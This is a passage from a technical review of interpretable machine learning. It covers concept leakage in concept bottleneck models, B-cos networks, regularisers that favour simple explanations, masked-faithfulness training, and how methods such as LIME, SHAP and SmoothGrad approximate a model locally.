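A concept score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than the yes-or-no label it is meant to predict. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image, using concepts such as "high grade". The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the image contains any trace of the spread, joint training could produce a score of 0.95 for high-grade tumours that have spread and 0.75 for those that have not. Both scores round to "high grade", so the concept looks accurate, but h uses the difference between them to choose the treatment. If a doctor corrected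 0.75 to 1 just to confirm the grade, the model would respond as if the cancer had spread.

This is concept leakage, and its definition uses mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A score ĉᵢ leaks information about the outcome y if it is more informative than the true label cᵢ:

I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

A soft concept score ĉᵢ leaks information about another concept cⱼ if I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ). *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures I(y; ĉ | c), the information that soft scores add about the outcome once the hard concepts are known.

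Joint training rewards leakage, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can also occur when the encoder is trained separately. They took handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and removed every four and five. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the true labels were always "no" and gave no information about whether a digit was odd. They trained the encoder first, without the odd/even task, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the two concept scores. The second network was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

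This happens because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it preserves some of the image's position relative to the others. In this experiment, the "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction of variation in the images, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the outcome was "yes" if at least two of three independent yes/no facts held. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The best possible AUC from only two of the facts is 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with labels for only those two reached 0.999, and each of its two scores predicted the missing fact with an AUC of about 0.75. Anyone reading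 the final weights would attribute the third fact's influence to the two named concepts.

Two other remedies also failed. Adding an unlabelled variable to capture the missing fact didn't work reliably, and the variable sometimes picked up information about the labelled variables. Removing correlation between concepts wasn't enough, because uncorrelated variables can still carry information about one another.

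### Removing leakage and its cost

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 limits how much information each can carry, but it doesn't ensure that a score carries only information about its concept. Parisini and colleagues hold that hard bottlenecks cannot leak by definition, since h never influences g and receives only 0s and 1s. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree, having found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts captured a surprising amount about the images. This is plausible, because k yes/no answers can divide the images into as many as 2ᵏ groups. An encoder's mistakes can leak too. In a set of digits with no fours, the true label for "four" is always "no", but an encoder that mistook some nines for fours would answer "yes" only for odd digits. The rounded answer would then give h information about the outcome that the true label doesn't, which would satisfy Parisini and colleagues'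 own inequality.

Rounding the concept scores can also reduce accuracy. In the experiment with the missing fact, a model limited to the two true labels could reach an AUC of 0.875 at best, well below the leaky bottleneck's 0.999. Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty about each concept, which soft scores preserve. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) aims to keep that benefit while reducing leakage.

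Other researchers have developed ways to detect leakage. *GlanceNets* (2022) proposes a "leak-proof" model and tests it on a version of the digit task, where any accuracy above 50 per cent counts as leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one classifier on the true concept labels and another on the learned scores, starting with the concepts least related to the outcome. The leakage score is how much the second classifier outperforms the first on average.

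*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model after moving the concept labels to random images. The labels are then unrelated to the image and its class, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way. A second test replaces the model's concept scores with the true ones, which lowers accuracy if the model depends on something else in its scores. The paper's own model, which represents dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage in either test. A label-free bottleneck, which uses no human concept labels, leaked strongly because its last step could recover the class from continuous scores.

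Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. With only 22 concepts for identifying bird species, an independently trained bottleneck reached 47.61 per cent accuracy. A hybrid that also passed 500 unlabelled variables to the last step reached 73.31 per cent, and it predicted the concepts almost as accurately as the bottleneck did. Training also penalised the hybrid for wrong predictions made after the true concept values had replaced its own. With this penalty, it responded well to such interventions, which similar models often fail to do.

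Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models to see whether the hybrid still used the concepts. On average 4.31 of the five matched, about as many as between two training runs of the strict bottleneck (4.45). Without the extra penalty, only 2.01 matched. This is good evidence that the hybrid used the named concepts in a similar way, but it doesn't show that those concepts account for its predictions, since 500 small weights can have a large combined effect. The unlabelled variables must affect the predictions considerably, because the hybrid was almost 26 points more accurate.

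Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict bottleneck with missing concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. Oh and Jin's distinction between reliability and faithfulness helps here. A missing concept makes a strict bottleneck's predictions less reliable, but the concept scores still determine them. In the hybrid, a list of concepts is an incomplete account of the model itself. A user who mainly wants to correct mistakes may reasonably prefer the hybrid, while one who must state everything a decision was based on has reason to prefer the strict version.

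These figures compare two bottlenecks, so they don't measure the loss against an unrestricted network. If an unrestricted network did at least as well as the hybrid, the strict bottleneck's loss on this task would be at least 26 points. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that label-free bottlenecks still tend to perform worse than unrestricted networks. Parisini and colleagues report that concept embedding models, which give the last step a whole vector for each concept, often match unrestricted networks. They attribute this accuracy mainly to extra information in the vectors, and conclude that these models favour accuracy over interpretability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how bottlenecks for language models can also include an unlabelled channel.

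### B-cos networks

A B-cos network has no named concepts. It changes the calculation inside each neuron so that, for any one input, the whole network collapses to a single linear map. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results, which gives w·x. In Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, each neuron computes

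(ŵ·x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input points in the same direction. For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number, so the neuron acts as a linear formula with rescaled weights. A layer of such neurons acts as a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives

f(x) = W(x)x

A B-cos network is also a linear formula whose coefficients depend on the input, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the network's output. Standard ReLU networks reduce to a linear formula for each input too, but their coefficients usually look like noise. When B is greater than 1, a B-cos neuron responds strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input, so training turns the weights toward patterns typical of each class. The resulting coefficient maps often resemble the object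 in the photograph.

The contributions in the map sum exactly to the output, but they don't predict how the output changes when an input changes. Suppose B = 2, the input is (3, 4) and a neuron has weights (1, 0). The product ŵ·x is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 1.8. The first input contributes all of it and the second contributes zero. Raising the second input from 4 to 5 still lowers the cosine to about 0.51 and the output to about 1.54.

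An exact map can be hard to interpret for other reasons too. Böhle and colleagues found that some networks used the edges of the image to raise the scores of every class, and used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps correctly highlighted the edges, but a reader could learn little about the object from them. The researchers changed the training targets to encourage the networks to use positive evidence instead. They also removed the constant terms that networks usually add, because a map of the inputs leaves them out. In some test networks, those constants accounted for most of the difference between the two leading classes.

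In 2023, B-cos versions of standard image networks lost between 0.2 and 2.0 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, under an ordinary training schedule. The smallest vision transformer lost 10.3 points, while the larger ones lost less than one. More recently, *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) reports results on chest X-rays, and *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) reports results for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. The F1 scores in the table combine the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

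| Task | Measure | Unrestricted | B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | Accuracy | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | Share of cases found | 50.6% | 74.8% |
| Compounds active against lung cancer | F1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Compounds that inhibit HIV | F1 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Patterns in artificial networks | F1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | F1 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

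The loss in performance varies with the task, and on the two chemistry tasks it is large enough to matter to someone screening drugs. On the X-rays, the B-cos network found many more cases of pneumonia but was less accurate overall, so it must have raised more false alarms. Lowering the threshold for a positive diagnosis would have a similar effect in any classifier. But on a larger network, Arya and colleagues also report a rise in AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, from 82 to 88 per cent. Their B-cos maps initially had a grid pattern that made them unsuitable for clinical use. The grid came from how the network shrinks an image between layers, and blurring before each reduction removed it.

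The exponent B gives designers some control over the trade-off. On small photographs, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 92.4 per cent but made the maps better at locating objects. On the lung cancer data, Groß and colleagues found that raising B from 1 to 2 improved F1 from 0.581 to 0.703, because at B = 1 the neurons are effectively linear and cannot represent enough. Raising B above 2 slightly reduced performance.

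*B-cosification* (2024) converts an already trained network into a B-cos network by replacing its neurons and then continuing training. The converted networks kept their accuracy, and some reached the same performance up to nine times faster than B-cos networks trained from scratch, although the larger vision transformers showed no speedup.

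## Penalising complexity during training

Each of these designs settles before training which part of the model will be simple. A regulariser instead charges every function in H for its distance from a simple class G:

minimise, over f in H, average loss(f) + λ × distance(f, G)

The distance is the mismatch between f and the closest member of G. At λ = 0, training is ordinary, and any simplification has to come from a post-hoc explanation. As λ grows, the result approaches that of a hard restriction to G. At intermediate values of λ, training produces a model outside G but close to something in it.

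Dziugaite and colleagues allow for such models. They note that people often call a classifier interpretable if a simple surrogate approximates it well, and that the approved subset of H can consist of all such classifiers. A classifier must then be close enough to G to belong to the subset, whereas a penalty allows any distance from G but grows with that distance.

### How much ripple a penalty removes

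Suppose that the world follows x + 0.1 sin(50x) and that training chooses the height a of the ripple in the model x + a sin(50x). The mean squared error of the fit is (0.1 − a)²/2. The model's slope differs from that of the line x by 50a cos(50x), which has a mean square of 1250a². A penalty on this gap gives the objective

(0.1 − a)²/2 + λ × 1250a²

which is smallest at a = 0.1/(1 + 2500λ).

| λ | Ripple height a | Fit error | Gap in slopes | Share of the range where the model falls |
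|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 12.5 | 44% |
| 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 3.125 | 37% |
| 0.0016 | 0.02 | 0.0032 | 0.5 | 0% |
| very large | near 0 | near 0.005 | near 0 | 0% |

The first reductions in the ripple add little fit error. Halving it removes three quarters of the gap and adds a quarter of the fit error that a pure line would add. But the line still gives the wrong direction on 37 per cent of the range, and correcting that everywhere raises the added error to 64 per cent of the pure line's. If the ripple was only noise in the sample, shrinking it loses no real accuracy.

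The choice of distance matters as much as λ. A penalty on the gap in outputs would be λa²/2, and halving the ripple would then take λ = 1 instead of 0.0004, a 2,500-fold increase. At λ = 0.0004, this penalty would barely reduce the ripple.

### Short trees

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, used short decision trees as the simple class. During training, they fitted a tree to the network's own yes/no predictions and penalised the network for the tree's average path length, which is the average number of questions an input goes through to reach a leaf. If half the patients reach a leaf after two questions and half after four, the average path length is 3. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) defends this measure by arguing that it counts exactly the checks a person must make to work out an average prediction.

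Gradient descent can't use the path length directly because fitting a tree is not differentiable. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. They gave it 50 to 100 examples of weights for which they had fitted the tree and measured the true path length. The main network is trained against this estimate, which they found followed the true value.

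The method was tested on recurrent networks, which read a record one time step at a time, using hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. At path lengths of 2 to 10, the AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than with the usual penalties on the size of the weights. The networks also predicted better than decision trees trained directly on the data. A sepsis specialist thought it sensible that the tree for mechanical ventilation relied on measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger, because it gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of dying.

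This penalty favours short trees but does not require the tree to agree with the network. Across 12 prediction tasks, the two agreed on 81 to 93 per cent of test cases. Agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital, so a strange prediction from the tree on that task may not reflect the network. The comparison with ordinary trees also somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because it combines the network's accuracy with the tree's short path. Part of the network's advantage may come from cases where the tree fails to match its predictions. A tree trained directly on the data is less accurate, but its explanation always matches its predictions.

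A single tree may also be too simple for the whole input space. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) uses a separate tree for each of several regions. This requires a separate path-length estimator for each region, and training even one can be difficult.

### Small input gradients

A cheaper penalty needs no surrogate. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, minimised

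average loss + λ × squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input

so that a slight change to a pixel should not change the loss much. Drucker and Le Cun had introduced the idea in 1992 as "double backpropagation". Ross and Doshi-Velez tried it on three sets of images of digits and letters, choosing the λ that best resisted deliberately altered images while keeping at least 97 per cent of the ordinary accuracy. The penalised networks were much more accurate than undefended ones on images that someone had altered to fool other networks. They remained vulnerable to alterations aimed at them specifically, so their outputs could still change sharply close to a real image.

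Ross and Doshi-Velez also report that the gradients became easier to read as reasons for a prediction, but the evidence for this is thinner. In their pilot study, 11 people judged whether the networks' mistakes on altered images looked reasonable, which doesn't show whether anyone understood the networks better.

Because the penalty acts on the gradient of the loss, a network can lower it by becoming more confident instead of smoother. When the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, the loss is nearly flat whatever the network computes. In the same experiments, another training method, defensive distillation, had a similar effect. The networks' loss gradients vanished, so an attack that followed those gradients left the images unchanged, but the networks failed on images altered to fool other models. A variant of the penalty replaces the correct label with equal probabilities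 for all classes, which prevents a network from lowering the penalty by becoming more confident. Ross and Doshi-Velez used the original in their main experiments because it gave the best robustness.

Steepness is a doubtful measure of complexity. The function 10x is steep and would receive a large gradient penalty, even though it is a straight line.

### Small errors in a local surrogate

ExpO, short for explanation-based optimisation, penalises only what a straight line cannot describe. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, minimised

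average over training inputs x of [loss at x + λ × error of the best linear fit to f around x]

They estimated this error with a least-squares fit to the model's outputs at random points around x. Every step is differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce the total. The method works with any differentiable model. There must be more points than features, otherwise the fit would be exact and the penalty would be zero. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

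ExpO was tested on seven regression datasets and one dataset of hospital deaths. The models were then explained with LIME, a popular method that fits a linear formula around one input, and LIME's error was measured on test data. This error fell from 0.140 to 0.057 on the housing data and from 0.033 to 0.0025 on the wine data. Most improvements exceeded 50 per cent, and the smallest were around 25 per cent. Prediction error fell on three of the regression datasets and stayed about the same on the others. The explanations could also become shorter. For one house, LIME gave non-zero weights to all 11 features when explaining the ordinary model, but to only seven when explaining the penalised one.

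ExpO also compared well with a hard restriction, the self-explaining network. On a breast cancer dataset, the ExpO model was considerably more accurate but slightly harder to explain. Raising λ until the two models were about equally accurate made the ExpO model the easier one to explain.

Plumb and colleagues then asked 60 people to raise a model's predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, with a fresh explanation after each change. They dropped six participants whose very long rounds looked like random clicking. The other 54 needed 8.00 changes on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Twenty-eight found the ExpO explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary model's, and 15 had no preference. Some who preferred the ordinary model liked that its predicted price could jump into the target range unexpectedly, so the number of changes slightly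 understates how poor its explanations were. The experiment is better evidence than an error score alone because people had to act on the explanations.

Serious mistakes are still possible when the ExpO penalty is small. The penalty measures outputs, so in a neighbourhood several ripples wide, the ripple would barely affect it. It is also an average over the neighbourhood, so it can hide large errors on some inputs. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that LIME could have a lower average error than another method but do worse on the inputs that matter most to a reader, those that share the explained input's values for the features in the explanation.

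A model that is easy to explain with one type of surrogate may be hard to explain with another. Plumb and colleagues point out that even a small decision tree is hard to explain with a local linear formula, because the tree's output jumps at each threshold. A team should therefore choose a penalty that matches the type of explanation its readers will get.

### Short sufficient reasons

Some explanations are sets of input features rather than formulas. A sufficient reason is a set that fixes the predicted class even when the other features change. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that finding the smallest such set for a trained ReLU network is NP-complete even in the easiest version of the problem. Getting within a useful factor of the smallest size is also hard.

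Their alternative is to train the network to supply the set itself. The network produces its prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for every feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the set S. The network then processes the input a second time with S intact and the other features changed. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ × loss from a changed prediction on the second pass + ξ × sum of the scores

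The middle term makes S sufficient and the last one makes it small. Without the last term, the network could simply select every feature.

What counts as sufficient depends on how the other features change. Bassan and colleagues set them to a fixed baseline, drew them at random, or let an algorithm search for small changes that would alter the prediction. The last version gave these results on images:

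| Images | Share of features in S | Predictions that held | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7% |

On ImageNet, the sets took about a ten-thousandth of a second to produce, while post-hoc searches on ordinary networks took two to four minutes. One of those searches, Anchors, found sets that held more often (88.94 per cent) but covered 20 per cent of the image.

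The search that produced the set of 0.46 per cent could change each of the other pixels by at most 0.12, so most of the picture was still there. When Bassan and colleagues blacked out everything outside S on the handwritten digits, the set grew from 1.42 to 23.69 per cent of the image, and accuracy fell by 1.26 per cent. The small sets show which pixels must be protected from interference, but they don't show that the network could recognise the image from those pixels alone.

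On text, the trained sets' main advantage was speed on one task and faithfulness on the other. For film reviews, they covered 29 per cent of the words and preserved the model's prediction 98.05 per cent of the time when a mask symbol replaced the rest. A post-hoc search called SIS did about as well with 23 per cent of the words, but took 15 seconds per review. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the trained sets preserved the prediction 95.88 per cent of the time and SIS's sets only 49.29 per cent, but the trained sets were three times as large. Accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent on both tasks.

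Selected features can also pass a test of sufficiency without having anything to do with why the network made its prediction. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 finding by Jethani and colleagues that a model trained jointly to select features often learns to encode the prediction in its selection. For example, it could keep a patch in the top left corner for every cat and one in the bottom right for every dog, and the predictor would learn to infer the class from the patch's position. This seems possible in the design of Bassan and colleagues too, because the selector and the predictor share their hidden layers, and their measure of faithfulness would not reveal it.

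### Training a model so that explanations can be tested

A team can also train a model without limiting its complexity, but in a way that lets people check explanations of it later. To test comprehensiveness on text, researchers remove the supposedly important words and see whether the model does worse than when they remove random words. But the model may do worse only because it was not trained on texts with missing words. Retraining it on such texts avoids this problem, but the test then applies to a different model from the one in use.

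In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) trained models to handle text with missing words. They used RoBERTa, a language model whose pretraining already includes filling in some masked words. While adapting it to a task, they left half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and masked that share of its words at random. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on intact text, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial tasks.

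One test of whether masked texts had become familiar to the model compared its internal activations on them with those on masked validation data. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that an input is familiar. A simpler check is whether a model that sees only masks does at least as well as always guessing the most common answer. The models trained with masking did, and ordinary ones did worse.

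Comparing explanations of the same model then takes little computation. Madsen and colleagues masked the words that each explanation ranked as most important in steps, recomputing the ranking after each step because a word can become important once its synonym is masked. Their score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, so zero means no better than random. On sentences from film reviews, ranking words by the size of the gradient scored 12.2 per cent, and ranking them by the signed product of the gradient and the input scored −3.7 per cent. Masking each word in turn and recording the effect scored 51.6 per cent, and searching for the masking order that most damages the model's predictions scored 56.4 per cent.

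The last two figures need careful interpretation because both methods use masking themselves, and the search optimises the quantity that the score measures. Both methods can also identify words that support the predicted label, so that masking them pushes the model towards the opposite label. A ranking without signs cannot do this. The negative score is still informative, because it means that the ranking did worse than a random choice of words.

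Training with masks lets a team detect a bad explanation, which none of the penalties does by itself. It does not make the model simpler, and Madsen and colleagues say it does not guarantee that a good explanation exists.

### Simple near the training data, complex elsewhere

All the penalties are averages over training inputs or points near them, so a model can satisfy them and still be complicated elsewhere. Suppose the training inputs all lie between 0 and π, where the true function is a straight line. A model that follows the line up to π and adds the ripple beyond it has no prediction loss and no penalty, but its gap in slopes beyond π is still 12.5. A gradient penalty measures the slope only at the training inputs, so a flexible network could in principle satisfy it at each input and still be steep in between. ExpO leaves less room for this because it samples a neighbourhood around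 each input.

For new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, proved a limit on how much worse local explanations can get. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

expected error at new inputs ≤ average error at training inputs + ρ × R

R measures how flexible the local explanations are, and for linear formulas it shrinks like 1/√m with m training examples. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and √m if none overlap. In the latter case, ρ cancels the shrinking of R, so more data does not help. In a simple setting with 10,000 examples, neighbourhoods that each cover 1 per cent of the data give ρ = 10 and an extra term of about 0.1. If each covers a ten-thousandth of the data, ρ is 100 and the term is about 1.

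Wide neighbourhoods therefore generalise better to new inputs, but a line fits them less well. Plumb and colleagues trained on neighbourhoods five times as wide as those they used to test the explanations, and the improvements appeared on test data. An earlier workshop paper with the same title, by Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), gives its own bound. That bound assumes much of what one would want to know, because it requires a limit on how much the trained model varies within every neighbourhood, including those not seen in training.

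Neither bound covers kinds of input that are missing from the training data. Random points around a real record can also be unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Li and colleagues warn that explanations may fit the model's erratic behaviour on such points and fit its behaviour on realistic ones less well. A penalty computed on unrealistic points would reduce the model's accuracy somewhat to make it simpler on inputs that don't occur.

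Most of these penalties need no labels, because they measure how closely a line or a short tree matches the model's outputs, not the right answers. A team can therefore compute the penalty on unlabelled records from the population the model will serve, including groups that the labelled data barely covers. It can also keep some of those records out of training and use them afterwards to measure how closely the line or tree matches the model.

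## Fitting a simple surrogate after training

A penalty can only work during training. If training is over, or another company trained the model, a team has to take the function f as it is and fit the line or tree to it.

### The procedure

Fitting a surrogate requires first choosing the simple class G, the inputs on which the surrogate should match the model, and the loss that measures a mismatch. A lender might choose linear formulas with at most five terms, records similar to one applicant's, and the squared difference between outputs. Labels are easier to get than in the original training, because the model's outputs serve as the labels and the model can be run on any generated input.

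The team should then measure the surrogate's error on fresh inputs. Han and colleagues recommend splitting the perturbed inputs into training, validation and test sets, and they knew of no implementation of LIME that did so. The split matters most when there are few perturbed inputs. A linear formula for 24 features has 25 coefficients, so it can usually match 25 perturbed copies of a record perfectly, whatever the model computes. Its error on those copies would not indicate its error on others. Fresh inputs are easy to generate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, measures error as the root-mean-square difference between surrogate and model on 50,000 newly generated inputs within a fixed radius of the explained one.

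A large error on fresh inputs may mean that G is too small. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares local surrogates for increasingly complex networks on five datasets, using R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that a surrogate reproduces. The R² of linear surrogates fell quickly as the networks became more complex, and tree surrogates stopped fitting well at two or three layers. A neural decision tree, which combines a tree with a network, kept a high R² throughout, but it is presumably harder to read than a plain tree.

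### Eight methods with one simple class

Popular methods for explaining a single prediction have different origins. In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around one input. Lundberg and Lee based SHAP (2017) on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Other methods began as ways to draw cleaner pictures of gradients.

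Han and colleagues proved that eight of these methods solve the same problem, which they call local function approximation. In all eight, G is the class of linear formulas, and the explanation is the list of coefficients. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. In the table, switching a feature "off" means setting it to zero, and a loss on "outputs" or "gradients" is the squared difference between the outputs or gradients of f and g.

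| Method | What it reports for each feature | Neighbourhood of x₀ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slope of the output at x₀ | x₀ plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Average slope over noisy copies of x₀ | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Coefficient of a linear fit to the outputs on noisy copies | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
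| Integrated gradients | Average slope on the straight path from zero to x₀, times the feature's value | x₀ times one random number between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Slope at x₀, times the feature's value | x₀ times one number just below 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Coefficient of a linear fit to the outputs with random features off | On/off patterns, with more weight on those closer to x₀ | Outputs |
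| KernelSHAP | Average change from switching the feature on, over all orders of switching features on | On/off patterns, with most weight on those with very few or nearly all features on | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Drop in the output when only this feature is off | One feature at a time | Outputs (as changes) |

The choice of neighbourhood and loss can change both the sign and the size of an explanation, even for a function of one variable. For example, the model f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) has a ripple that is falling steeply at x = 3.204. The plain gradient there is −4.0. SmoothGrad gives −3.4 with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, 0.78 with 0.05, and 1.0 with 0.1. Integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all give 3.2, the change in output between x = 0 and x = 3.204. Gradient × input gives −12.8. Each number is correct for its own neighbourhood and loss, but someone who saw only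 −4.0 and 3.2 would think the methods contradicted each other.

### SmoothGrad as a fitted line

The SmoothGrad row takes only a few steps to prove. Draw n noise vectors ξ₁, …, ξₙ and let g be a linear formula with coefficients w. The gradient of g is w everywhere, so the gradient-matching loss is

L(w) = average over i of ‖∇f(x₀ + ξᵢ) − w‖²

Its derivative with respect to w is −2 times the average of ∇f(x₀ + ξᵢ) − w. Setting this to zero gives

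w = average over i of ∇f(x₀ + ξᵢ)

This is exactly the SmoothGrad explanation if both use the same n noisy copies. As the noise shrinks to zero, it becomes the gradient at x₀, which is the plain-gradient row. Matching gradients doesn't determine the constant term of g, so the surrogate's outputs could all be off by the same amount.

C-LIME fits outputs instead of gradients, but its coefficients approach the same values as the number of copies grows. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², least squares gives a w equal to the expected value of f(x₀ + ξ)ξ divided by σ², which is the expected gradient by Stein's lemma. Agarwal and colleagues had already proved in 2021 that the two methods agree in expectation.

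The derivation also provides an error measure for SmoothGrad. The smallest possible value of L is the variance of the gradients around their average, and this variance is the explanation gap for the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad already computes these gradients, so reporting their variance takes almost no extra computation. For the ripple with noise of 0.1, the variance is again 12.5, so slopes in the neighbourhood typically differ from the reported one by 3.5.

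### Methods that do not approximate the function

Four well-known methods, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, don't fit the framework. They work backwards through a network's layers using modified rules for computing gradients, so they can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function with different weights. An approximation to a function can't depend on how the function is implemented, so these methods must be doing something other than approximating it.

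Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad, citing theoretical findings that these methods' explanations are independent of the model being explained. They cite similar work on guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. Methods that drop the sign of the gradient fail because no choice of neighbourhood can restore it. If a feature's true coefficient is −2, for example, the explanation is 2.

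The excluded methods may still be useful. Someone who wants to know about a network's internal layers may need an explanation that depends on the implementation. But there is no clear way to say how closely such an explanation matches f, so a team would have to evaluate it another way.

### The model-recovery test

Local function approximation can return f itself when f belongs to G. Han and colleagues test whether each method does so under some setting of the noise.

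Suppose a credit model is f = 3a + b, and an applicant has a = 1 and b = 10. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return the coefficients, (3, 1). The other five methods fail because they multiply each coefficient by the applicant's value and return (3, 10), which also ranks b above a. Han and colleagues trace the failure to the loss these methods use, which gives the surrogate g the noise instead of the perturbed input. Giving g the perturbed input removes the multiplication and turns integrated gradients into an average gradient.

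Failing this test is not always a fault. The list (3, 10) correctly gives how much each feature contributes to the applicant's score, compared with an applicant who has zeros, which is what someone needs to divide up the score. Someone who wants to know what a small change would do needs (3, 1) instead. For a linear model, dividing (3, 10) by the inputs gives (3, 1), provided that no input is zero.

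On/off methods have a more serious weakness when features are continuous, because they evaluate each feature at only two values. The ripple is zero at both x = 0 and x = π, so an on/off method gives a rise of π over a distance of π, or a slope of 1. The model's slope at x = π is actually 6, and taking more samples would not reveal the ripple.

Han and colleagues therefore recommend methods that add noise for continuous features and methods that switch features on or off for binary ones. None of the eight methods qualifies for features with several discrete values, so they suggest building a new one by choosing the model class, neighbourhood, loss and type of perturbation.

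The experiments used data on life expectancy in 193 countries (2,938 records) and on home-equity credit applications (9,871 records), with 100 test cases explained by each method. Explanations from a standard software library closely matched those from the corresponding rows of the framework. When the model was linear, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad recovered its coefficients, and the methods that scale or switch features returned the coefficients multiplied by the inputs, as expected from the theory.

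### No explanation suits every neighbourhood

A surrogate that fits one neighbourhood well may fit another badly. Han and colleagues call their version of this claim a "no free lunch" theorem. Define the distance from the model to the simple class as

d(f, G) = the smallest value, over all g in G, of the largest loss between f and g on any input

By the theorem, any explanation g* that fits some neighbourhood of x₀ to within ε has a largest loss of at least d(f, G) on another neighbourhood.

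To prove this, let x′ be the input where g* has its largest loss, and let the new neighbourhood be the line segment from x₀ to x′. The segment contains x′, so the largest loss of g* on it equals its largest loss anywhere. That loss is at least d(f, G), because d(f, G) is the smallest maximum loss that any member of G can achieve.

The proof assumes almost nothing about the model, the simple class or the original neighbourhood, and its conclusion is correspondingly modest. It gives a lower bound on the largest loss in the new neighbourhood, but the average loss there may still be tiny. The inputs between x₀ and x′ also may not matter to anyone. If f belongs to G, then d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules out nothing.

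The actual error can also be far larger than the guaranteed one. Every straight line is off from the rippled model by at least about 0.1 somewhere, and that minimum is all the theorem guarantees. But the tangent at x = 3.204, which has slope −4, is off by 16 at x = 0. Günther and colleagues prove that knowing a model's gradient at one input does not restrict its outputs at a finite sample of other inputs.

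In another experiment, Han and colleagues altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important, which should barely change the output if the ranking is right. The methods that scale or switch features did best when they set these features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise. A team that picks a faithfulness test without considering the neighbourhood has therefore largely determined which method will do best.

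### Trees that describe the whole model

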